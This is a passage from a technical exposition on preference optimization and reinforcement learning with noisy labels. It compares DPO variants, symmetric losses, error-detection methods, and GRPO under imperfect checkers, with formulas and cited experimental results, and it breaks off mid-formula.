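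rDPO rewards large margins by just enough to offset the flips. To see this, take a pair whose correctly marked margin is $z$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the mark is right and the loss is $L(z) - cz$, where $c = \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With probability ε the mark is wrong and the loss is $L(-z) + cz$. The average is $L(z) + \varepsilon z - c(1-2\varepsilon)z$, and the last two terms cancel. On average, then, rDPO's loss on the flipped data equals DPO's loss on the clean data, and the fitted margin returns to 2.20.

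The price is variance. A flip changes the loss on a pair by $z/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the variance that flips add is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,z^2$$

For a pair with margin $z$, random label flips give rDPO's loss a variance of $0.44z^2$ at a flip rate of 0.2 and $6z^2$ at 0.4, so more data is needed to average the errors out. rDPO also has a larger gradient with respect to the margin than DPO on every pair, including the mislabeled ones, and this gradient never shrinks to zero. If the model can memorize the training pairs, the loss therefore keeps falling without limit as the margins grow. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

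The correction also requires knowing ε. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and the developer sets it to 0.1. The fitted margin for the preference of 0.9 is then 1.39, which is still too small but closer to the true margin than DPO's. If the developer sets it to 0.3, there is no finite fit, because the marks agree more often than a flip rate of 0.3 would allow. Guessing too low is therefore safer. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by testing several values on held-out data (cross-validation), but if the held-out marks have the same errors, the developer would need some other measure of success.

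In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the preference labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as DPO on clean data, while DPO on the flipped data scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. This setup suits rDPO unusually well, because rDPO was given the true flip rate and the reward doesn't penalize reviews for being too positive.

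Later tests of rDPO gave conflicting results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, had GPT-5 compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. Llama 3.2 3B won an average of 84.7% of comparisons after rDPO and 71.4% after DPO, across two datasets and three flip rates. Nishimori and colleagues found no advantage, even when they gave rDPO the true flip rate. However, the rDPO formula in their appendix has a plus sign where the original has a minus. If their code used this formula, they tested a rescaled cDPO instead of rDPO.

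The evidence on cDPO is more consistent, and mostly negative. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with plain DPO on three models and seven benchmarks, and cDPO did worse in 18 of 21 cases. cDPO's label smoothing did help in one test by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, who used it to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.87, though their own correction reached 0.94.

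### Symmetric losses

A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every margin. Random flips can't change which model has the lowest expected loss, because

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(z)\big)$$
$$= (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

The flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the best model of any given kind on clean data is still the best on flipped data. The developer only needs to know that the flip rate ε is below one half.

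DPO's loss lacks this property. The same algebra rewrites its average loss as $(1-2\varepsilon)L(z) + \varepsilon\,[L(z) + L(-z)]$, and the part in brackets is twice the loss that Srivastava and colleagues used for ties. Under DPO, flipping 20% of the marks therefore has the same effect as training on 60% correct pairs and 40% ties, and the ties pull every margin toward zero.

Nishimori and colleagues put symmetric losses into the DPO framework and called the result SymPO. They tested two versions on language models:

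- The sigmoid loss is $\sigma(-z)$. It falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises.
- The ramp loss is $\min\big(1, \max(0, \tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{2})\big)$. It falls in a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat everywhere else.

Both losses largely ignore pairs where the model ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. At a margin of −4, the sigmoid loss gives a pair a weight of 0.018, compared with 0.98 under DPO. This protects a model that already ranks responses correctly from pairs with reversed labels. It also slows the correction of a model that starts out confidently wrong, even if every pair is labeled correctly.

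In the experiment with digits, both losses did better than the logistic loss at every flip rate:

| Loss | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in DPO) | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged, $1-z$ | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

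The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it did poorly on clean data. It keeps pushing equally hard on every pair, including those the model already gets right. The proof covers all three symmetric losses, so symmetry alone does not make a loss good. The drop at 40%, even with the ramp loss, shows that the guarantee about expected loss doesn't protect a model trained on only 10,000 pairs.

For the language-model test, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for one pass over 20,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid version's win rate fell from 63.3% with no added flips to 60.7% with 40% flipped, while DPO's fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. On a set of conversations from Anthropic, the sigmoid version fell from 85.8% to 82.1% and DPO from 84.5% to 79.6%. The ramp version did no better than DPO on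 that set at the highest flip rate.

These advantages are modest, and on UltraFeedback more than half of the final gap existed before any labels were flipped. Errors in the original data could explain that, but the sigmoid loss might also suit the task for other reasons. The study's ten random seeds varied only the generated answers, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. DPO also lost little. The damage may have been so much smaller than with the digits because the model saw the data only once and had little chance to benefit from memorizing pairs.

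Symmetric losses discard information about how strong a preference is. For any preference above one half, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same ideal fit. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is still enough to improve the model. The change in the model's expected true reward equals the covariance, under the reference model, between an answer's true reward and the factor by which training has multiplied its probability. This covariance is positive if better answers always get larger factors. The theorem guarantees an improvement but not its size, and it assumes that the data covers every possible pair of answers.

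### Whether one-sided errors count as random

Errors in source-ordered pairs all favor the same source. Nishimori and colleagues argue that this one-sided noise is no harder to handle than symmetric noise. Suppose the stronger source's answer always comes first. If it is truly better in 80% of pairs, the marks are right in those pairs and wrong in the other 20%. Swapping the answers and their marks in a random half of the pairs leaves every pair's loss unchanged, because the margin's sign and the mark both reverse. The first answer is then truly better half of the time. The marks are wrong 20% of the time whether the first or second answer is better, so the noise looks symmetric with a flip rate of 0.2.

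But swapping the answers doesn't change which pairs are backwards. They are still exactly the pairs in which the weaker source did better. Let $z$ be the margin of the truly better answer over the worse one, and write $\mathbb{E}_S$ and $\mathbb{E}_W$ for averages over the pairs that the stronger and weaker sources won. The expected symmetric losses on clean and source-ordered marks are

$$\text{clean:}\quad (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(z)] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_W[\ell(z)]$$
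$$\text{source-ordered:}\quad (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(z)] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_W[\ell(z)] + \varepsilon K$$

If the two averages are equal for every model that training might reach, the source-ordered loss is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the clean loss plus a constant, and the guarantee holds. If they can differ, the errors are not random, even if the flip rate is right, and a model can lower the source-ordered loss by doing worse on the pairs that the weaker source won.

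When people mark answers shown in random order, pairs in which the first answer is better naturally resemble pairs in which the second is better. When the stronger source's answer is always labeled as better, the correctly labeled pairs resemble the backwards ones only if the two sources make similar mistakes. This is plausible if the stronger source loses mainly through occasional arithmetic slips, which look the same whichever source makes them. It fails if the stronger source loses mainly by refusing harmless requests. The model then learns to refuse from the backwards pairs, as readily with a symmetric loss as with DPO.

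Nishimori and colleagues say their analysis leaves out noise that depends on the pair. Their example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 also lies outside the range of error rates their theorem covers, although the calculation would still hold if the pairs resembled one another. A developer could check for noise that depends on the pair by taking tasks with known answers, putting the better response first in each pair, and training a classifier to guess which source it came from. If the classifier can do this from the sources' styles, the errors are predictable, and proofs that assume random flips no longer apply.

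### Finding the errors during training

Recent methods try to recognize individual backwards pairs. Wang and colleagues start from the fact that flips turn a probability of $\sigma(z)$ into $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\sigma(-z)$, and train the model so that this flipped probability matches the marks. Apart from a constant, their loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

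With unlimited data, this loss is lowest at the true margin, 2.20 in the running example, even though its average on flipped data differs from DPO's loss on clean data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected it as biased because of that difference. When data is limited, it has an advantage over rDPO because a single backwards pair can add only a bounded amount to the loss, and the pair's gradient shrinks as the model's margin for the opposite order grows.

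Wang and colleagues prove that setting ε too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that one answer is always certainly better, which makes the ideal margin infinite anyway. For a preference of 0.9 with a true flip rate of 0.2, setting ε to 0.3 would change the ideal margin from 2.20 to infinity, though it would still favor the right answer. In their tests with Llama 3.2 3B, their method had an average win rate of 85.9%, slightly above rDPO's 84.7%. On summaries of Reddit posts, it led DPO by 14 points with no added flips and by 21 points with 40% flipped, so most of its lead there didn't depend on the added flips.

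Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the flip rate instead of requiring it. Each annotator has a reliability $\eta$, the share of that annotator's marks that are right. For each pair, the method combines $\eta$ with the model's own current opinion to estimate the chance that the mark is correct:

$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(z)}{\eta\,\sigma(z) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-z)}$$

If the annotator is 80% reliable but the model gives the marked answer only a 10% chance of being better, $w$ is 0.31, and the method trains the model mostly toward the other answer. It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average of $w$ over that annotator's pairs, and repeats. With a fixed reliability, each DPO-based training step is the same as a step on Wang and colleagues' loss with $\varepsilon = 1-\eta$, so the method adds only the estimate of reliability.

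A developer with several pairs of source models could treat each pair as an annotator and estimate its reliability. But the estimate measures how closely the pair's labels agree with the model in training. Cao and colleagues' proof that it finds the true reliability assumes that this model's probabilities are correct. If the stronger model in every pair writes longer answers and the model in training has learned to favor length, every pair will look reliable.

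Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, adds the possibility that a pair is a tie. After a period of ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with a running average. A margin well above average suggests that the mark is right, one well below average suggests that it is backwards, and one near the average suggests a tie. Training then mixes three losses, which reinforce the mark, reverse it, or pull the margin toward zero. Allowing for ties suits source-ordered data, where many pairs may contain no difference in quality. But some margins are below average in any dataset, so the method would find some evidence of backwards marks even if every mark were right. It limits the effect by making only small corrections when the evidence is weak.

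Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. Cao and colleagues had reported gains of up to 7.0 points for RE-PO, but it did not do well here, losing to DPO on six of seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5 7B.

All three methods use the model's existing preferences to find the errors. This works best when those preferences are already roughly right and the data contains careless mistakes. It is less promising when developers use source-ordered pairs because nobody can judge the answers. The model may then be wrong about the same pairs as its sources, and the methods could override the correct marks it most needs to learn from.

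### A direction without a stopping point

Even correct comparisons indicate only which direction to move in, not how far, which is how the model that learned to prefer three headings to two ended up writing 81. The objective and its settings have to limit how far the model moves.

When judges disagree, DPO's ideal margin is finite, such as 2.20 for a preference of 0.9. If the chosen answer wins every time, as it does when the model can recognize which source wrote it, the ideal margin is infinite. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, sets a limit even then. Its loss in terms of the margin is $(z-\tfrac12)^2$, which is smallest when the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by $1/(2\beta)$ more than that of the rejected one. Random flips shrink IPO's fitted margins too, but all by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$.

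| Objective | Loss | Fitted margin if $p$ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 | Fitted margin if the marks never disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $L(z)$ | 1.05 | unlimited |
| cDPO | $L(z)+\varepsilon z$ | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | $L(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}z$ | 2.20 | unlimited |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\sigma(-z)]$ | 2.20 | unlimited |
| SymPO, sigmoid | $\sigma(-z)$ | unlimited | unlimited |
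| SymPO, ramp | $\min(1,\max(0,\frac12-\frac z2))$ | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| IPO | $(z-\frac12)^2$ | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The meaning of a margin also depends on β. If β is 1, a margin of 2.20 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by 9. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the same margin means a factor of 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. Small changes in each token's probability can multiply to a factor that large over an answer of several hundred tokens. Still, β affects how far the model moves at least as much as the choice of loss does. When the ideal margin is unlimited, β no longer sets an endpoint, so where training stops depends on the learning rate and number of steps.

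IPO's built-in limit has not made it reliably better than DPO. IPO beat DPO by 10 points on average in Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.2 3B, but in the film-review experiment it scored 0.82, below DPO's 0.88. A limit that isn't chosen for the task can stop the model too early or too late.

Early stopping means ending training before the loss has finished falling. In the film-review experiment, DPO with 40% flips scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400, and 0.88 from 600 onward. Stopping at 200 steps would have recovered much of the score lost to the flips. The low point came before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain it. Individual scores varied widely, so the exact shape of the curve may be partly chance. The developer could not have found the best stopping point from the training loss, and could find it here only because the sentiment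 classifier gave a trustworthy score.

### When both answers become less likely

Every objective in the table depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start with a log-probability of −100, and training moves them to −110 and −130. The gap has grown by 20 and the loss has fallen, but both answers are less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other answers, and the objective doesn't control which ones.

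*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and demonstrates it by training models on a single prompt with single-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

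This happens because a model chooses words by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each token, and preference training moves that state along the difference between the two answers' vectors. For "No" and "Never", subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they have in common, presumably including their negative meaning. The remaining vector may point toward "Yes" as easily as toward "No".

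For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected answers. Their score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement. Similar wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

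Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another and shifted some probability to compliance. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but the problem returned when more were kept.

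Making the two answers in a pair as alike as possible, as advised, carries a risk. If the model represents both answers in nearly the same way, training may push it toward something else entirely. Pairs that contrast fair feedback with flattering feedback should be safer than pairs of polite refusals, because the fair and flattering answers differ in meaning. Researchers can check this before training with the similarity score.

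Geng and colleagues also suspected displacement when training on pairs from two much larger models made their student worse, though nobody has tested this with the similarity score. The robust losses wouldn't prevent displacement, because they change how strongly each pair updates the model but still update it along the same difference between the two responses.

A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. The SFT loss is less suited to source-ordered pairs, because it would train the student to imitate chosen answers that may be worse than its own.

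### Matching the objective to what is known about ε

If the developer has no estimate of ε but expects it to be well below one half, one pass of ordinary DPO is a reasonable starting point. The sigmoid version of SymPO is also worth trying, especially if training will repeat the data several times. cDPO is mainly useful for capping the margins, and IPO does that without requiring ε.

Checking a few hundred pairs by hand gives a rough estimate of ε. Wang and colleagues' loss can use that estimate and tolerates a modest overestimate better than rDPO does. With rDPO, the developer should set ε at the low end of the plausible range and avoid long training.

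The flip rate may also differ between kinds of prompt. Since Wang and colleagues' correction works pair by pair, the developer can set a separate ε for each kind. Pairs from a kind of prompt with a flip rate near one half add almost nothing but noise and are better left out. If the rate is clearly above one half, the developer should reverse those pairs or find a better source for them.

When nobody can grade even a sample, the choice of loss matters less than whether the errors in the comparisons resemble random ones, and better sources or better-matched pairs will probably help more than a different loss. The developer can still save copies of the model throughout training and track the log-probability of the chosen answers. If it falls steadily, the developer has reason to read the model's current outputs, even if the loss looks good.

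## How much data random error costs

A better loss can keep random flips from distorting what a model learns, but only more data can make up for the information they destroy. The amount needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches one half.

### Why the cost grows with the square

Treat each pair as a vote on whether some change, such as showing the steps of a calculation, makes answers better. Suppose that among correctly marked pairs, 60% of the votes favor the change and 40% oppose it, a surplus of 0.2 per pair. If a random share ε of the marks are backwards, the surplus shrinks to 0.2 × (1 − 2ε). Over $n$ pairs the total surplus is proportional to $n(1-2\varepsilon)$, while chance moves the total by about $\sqrt{n}$ votes either way, almost regardless of the flip rate. The ratio of signal to chance is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,(1-2\varepsilon)$. To keep that ratio as high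 as it would be with clean marks, the developer has to multiply the number of pairs by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so matching 10,000 clean pairs takes about 28,000 noisy ones. At 0.45 the factor is 100, and at 0.5 no number of noisy pairs is enough.

The rule works best when the clean votes are almost evenly split. If 90% of them favored the change, their total would vary little, and flips would make the votes disagree more as well as shrink the surplus. A flip rate of 0.2 would then multiply the data needed by 5.9.

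The rule also assumes that every pair has a better answer. In the earlier example of two sources whose answers are good 70% and 60% of the time, the rule would turn the flip rate of 18% into a factor of 2.4. The true factor is about 100, because right pairs outnumber backwards ones by only 10 percentage points and the many pairs with no difference still add noise. For source-ordered pairs, it is safer to replace $1-2\varepsilon$ with the share of right pairs minus the share of backwards ones.

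The extra pairs have to be new, because going over the same set again only repeats its wrong marks.

### How many pairs to judge before training

A developer can test an ordering before training on it. A trusted judge compares a random sample of pairs without knowing which source wrote which answer, and the developer counts how often the judge agrees with the ordering. If the ordering were worthless, the judge would agree with it about half the time.

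The sample has to be large enough to tell real agreement from luck. By the usual standard, the test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rate of agreement is $c$, this takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{c(1-c)}}{c-0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that match those two standards. For an agreement of 55%, the answer is about 780. The table assumes a judge who is always right and pairs without ties.

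| Flip rate ε | True agreement | Training pairs needed to replace one clean pair | Judged pairs needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 2.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 6.3 | 47 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 25 | 194 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 100 | about 780 |
| 0.48 | 52% | 625 | about 4,900 |

The last two columns rise together because both depend on the same squared surplus. GPT-4o's judgments for the Tülu 3 data cost four cents a prompt, and at that rate 780 judgments would cost about 31 dollars. A specialist who needs an afternoon for each pair would take 780 afternoons.

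A fallible judge increases the number of pairs the test needs. If the judge is right 75% of the time and errs at random, a true agreement of 55% is measured as 52.5%, and the test needs about 3,140 pairs. If the judge's errors favor one source, no sample size is large enough to correct for them.

The 780 pairs test only the overall ordering. A developer who wants the same assurance for coding, medical and legal prompts separately needs 780 pairs of each. Severe reversals take far fewer pairs to find. In the earlier example where 80% of the pairs about jailbreak attempts were backwards, judging about 20 of those pairs would probably reveal the problem.

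### When errors come in clusters

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue of errors on several answers to the same prompt. For example, if a checker can't recognize that two ways of writing a square root are equal, it may reject all eight of a model's correct answers to one question.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this. If errors within a group of $k$ answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the group tells us as much about the error rate as

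$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated this correlation from 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave to mathematics problems. It came to 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. Eight answers therefore carry the information of 8/4.71, or about 1.7. Sampling more answers to the same prompt hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, here about 1.9. Even 64 answers would count as only 1.86.

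If the pairs in a developer's test came in groups of eight with this correlation, the test would need about 3,700 pairs instead of 780. Judging one pair from each of 780 prompts avoids this increase.

The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin points out that differences in difficulty between prompts could explain part of the overall figure, since hard prompts may produce many errors and easy ones few, even if errors on any one prompt are independent. Xin also derived the errors from rule-based verdicts rather than human labels. The 0.53 is better treated as a reason for caution when counting answers than as a constant that applies elsewhere.

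A small effective sample doesn't necessarily mean worse training. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others for the same prompt, can tolerate some shared errors better than independent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and corrupted 10% of the test results in several ways. The best score was 0.900 with clean results and 0.891 when they reversed the results for whole groups. It fell to 0.864 when they reversed all the results for single answers, and to 0.854 when they reversed individual test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with whole-group errors. Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, and the test had 90 problems, so the exact differences are uncertain.

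Algebra explains part of this. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so with a flip probability of 0.1 the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80%, of its clean value. Flipping single answers shrinks the average signal by about the same amount when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The two kinds of error differ more when all eight answers are right. If one flip hits the whole group, the rewards stay equal, so it does no harm. If each answer has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one reward will change 57% of the time. When exactly one does, GRPO gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Groups with only right answers become more common as the model improves, so independent errors may do more damage late in training.

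### A model of learning from a noisy checker

A checker can accept bad answers more often than it rejects good ones, so a single flip rate doesn't describe it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a checker's quality with Youden's index, $J$, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a $J$ of 0. If both kinds of error have the same rate $\varepsilon$, then $J = 1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor as before.

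Suppose a checker accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A good answer earns 0.5 more reward than a bad one on average, which is $J$. GRPO's advantage keeps this difference but divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. The expected advantage of a good answer therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If half of the model's answers are good, the gap is about 1.0 with this checker and 2.0 with a perfect one.

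Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are bad. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, training changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J$ is positive, bad answers become rarer until they disappear.
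- If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and the model only drifts.
- If $J$ is negative, bad answers take over.

As long as $J$ stays above 0, random error therefore slows the model's learning but doesn't change what it eventually learns. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that halving $J$ roughly doubles the training needed.

That estimate is too optimistic for hard prompts. With a perfect checker, $\sigma$ is small when nearly every answer is wrong, so dividing by it gives the rare correct answer more weight. Random errors keep $\sigma$ large, so this boost disappears. According to the equation, flipping 30% of rewards slows learning by a factor of 2.5 on a prompt the model solves half the time, but by a factor of about 8 on one it solves 2% of the time.

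Training also slows down near the end if the checker rejects some good answers. If it never rejects a good answer, the share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as long. If it rejects some, the share falls in inverse proportion to training time, and the same improvement takes ten times as long. A developer with a limited budget may find it hard to tell such slow progress from a worse final result.

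### What happened in code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated each problem's test results as the truth, then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each answer. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes over the problems, and they averaged five runs per setting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

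| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training switched from improving the model to harming it at the predicted point. Training with a checker only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while training with one that rejected 70% of good answers still helped.

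The results are much weaker evidence that noise leaves the endpoint unchanged, because no noisy run caught up with the clean one. With a $J$ of 0.7, the model achieved 73% of the clean run's gain, and with a $J$ of 0.3 it achieved 23% or 40%. We would expect gains roughly in line with $J$ if noise only slowed learning and training stopped early, but such gains would also fit a permanent limit on how much the model can improve. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes are too few to settle this.

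The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 show that $J$ alone doesn't determine how much harm errors do. Accepting bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones, and the formula $J/\sigma$ may explain why. When only 13% of answers are good, a checker that never accepts a bad answer gives out few rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and each reward has a large effect. The expected gap in advantage is 1.55 for that checker and 0.68 for the one that accepts 70% of bad answers. Groups of eight narrow the difference because many of the strict checker's groups contain no rewards, but its gap is still larger.

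### When random error lowers the final score

Results from other experiments differ on how much random error a model can withstand. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% reversed ($J = 0.2$), the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed, as expected.

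Much of the 67-point gain didn't require correct rewards. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model just for using stock phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and it reached 70.21% before declining. With accurate checking it reached only 5.6 points more than that, and the four-point loss from reversing 40% of the rewards is about two thirds of this difference.

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse, with its score on MATH-500 falling to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of questions. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, twice as high as in the run where Qwen2.5-7B's score did not collapse, so the equation predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

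El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped the rewards of individual answers, mostly while training with a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by $\sigma$. Their losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points:

| Study | Model and test | How the errors occurred | J | Clean score | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | whole group | 0.4 | 89.0 | about 87 |
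| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | whole question | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | single answer | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | single answer | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | single answer | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | single answer | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

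The same error rates barely lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score but cut Qwen3-4B's by 27 points, more than half. Llama-3.2-3B even scored slightly higher with these errors than with a milder set, which suggests that scores can differ by at least a point or two between runs by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop as large as Qwen3-4B's.

### Which assumptions explain the disagreement

The main theoretical disagreement comes from the KL penalty, which reinforcement learning often uses to keep a model close to its starting point. Its weight, $\beta$, has the same role as in DPO. Rad and colleagues derived the "rate, not fate" result without this penalty and set it to zero in their experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues included it and proved that random error then leads GRPO to a strictly lower final accuracy.

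The effect is easiest to calculate for Dr. GRPO. The ideal solution under the penalty multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. Suppose the model starts with 30% good answers and $\beta$ is 0.2. A perfect checker raises that to 98%, a checker with a $J$ of 0.4 raises it to 76%, and one with a $J$ of 0.1 raises it to 41%. More training doesn't help, because at these levels the weakened reward and the full-strength penalty balance. If $\beta$ were 0.02, even the checker with a $J$ of 0.1 would raise it to 98%. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their own equation, so the two theories don't conflict.

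A limited number of answers adds to the loss. The equation describes average behavior, as if each step used unlimited answers, and on that assumption a $J$ of 0.2 requires about five times as many steps. With a finite number of answers, chance also matters, and the square rule applies. Matching the signal-to-noise ratio of clean answers then takes 25 times as many answers at a $J$ of 0.2 and 100 times as many at 0.1. El Mansouri and colleagues didn't give their noisy runs extra training.

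Their correction for known error rates helps separate these causes. When used with Dr. GRPO, it multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which adds no information about which answers are right but still raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 31.6%. The recovered part of the loss presumably came from a reward too weak to overcome the penalty in the time available. Most of the loss remained, which is consistent with a shortage of data. The training setup may also have contributed, since Gupta and Joshi report that limiting the size of each update, as GRPO normally does, raised a noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test.

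Neither explanation covers Lv and colleagues' results, because they used no penalty and their Qwen model's scores had levelled off by step 150. Qwen's four-point loss might reflect very slow late progress or ordinary variation between runs. Llama's collapse probably has more to do with how rarely it answered correctly. In Rad and colleagues' model, learning requires some correct answers to reinforce, and noise slows it most when those are rare. A real model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a bad update on one question can damage its answers to others, and Llama had no penalty to pull it back toward its starting point. This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving Llama easier questions or restoring the penalty.

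All of these experiments make learning easier in one respect. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up again, so repeated passes could average them out. A real checker that wrongly rejects "0.5" will reject it every time, and a mislabeled preference pair keeps the same wrong label on every pass.

A developer can at least find out whether $J$ is positive before training. If $J$ is 0.1 and the checker accepts about half of all answers, it takes roughly 390 answers known to be good and 390 known to be bad to distinguish it from zero with 80% power. Measuring its size is harder. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, to estimate $J$ within a relative error of $\delta$ with 95% confidence, it is enough to have

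$$\frac{2\ln 80}{\delta^2 J^2}$$

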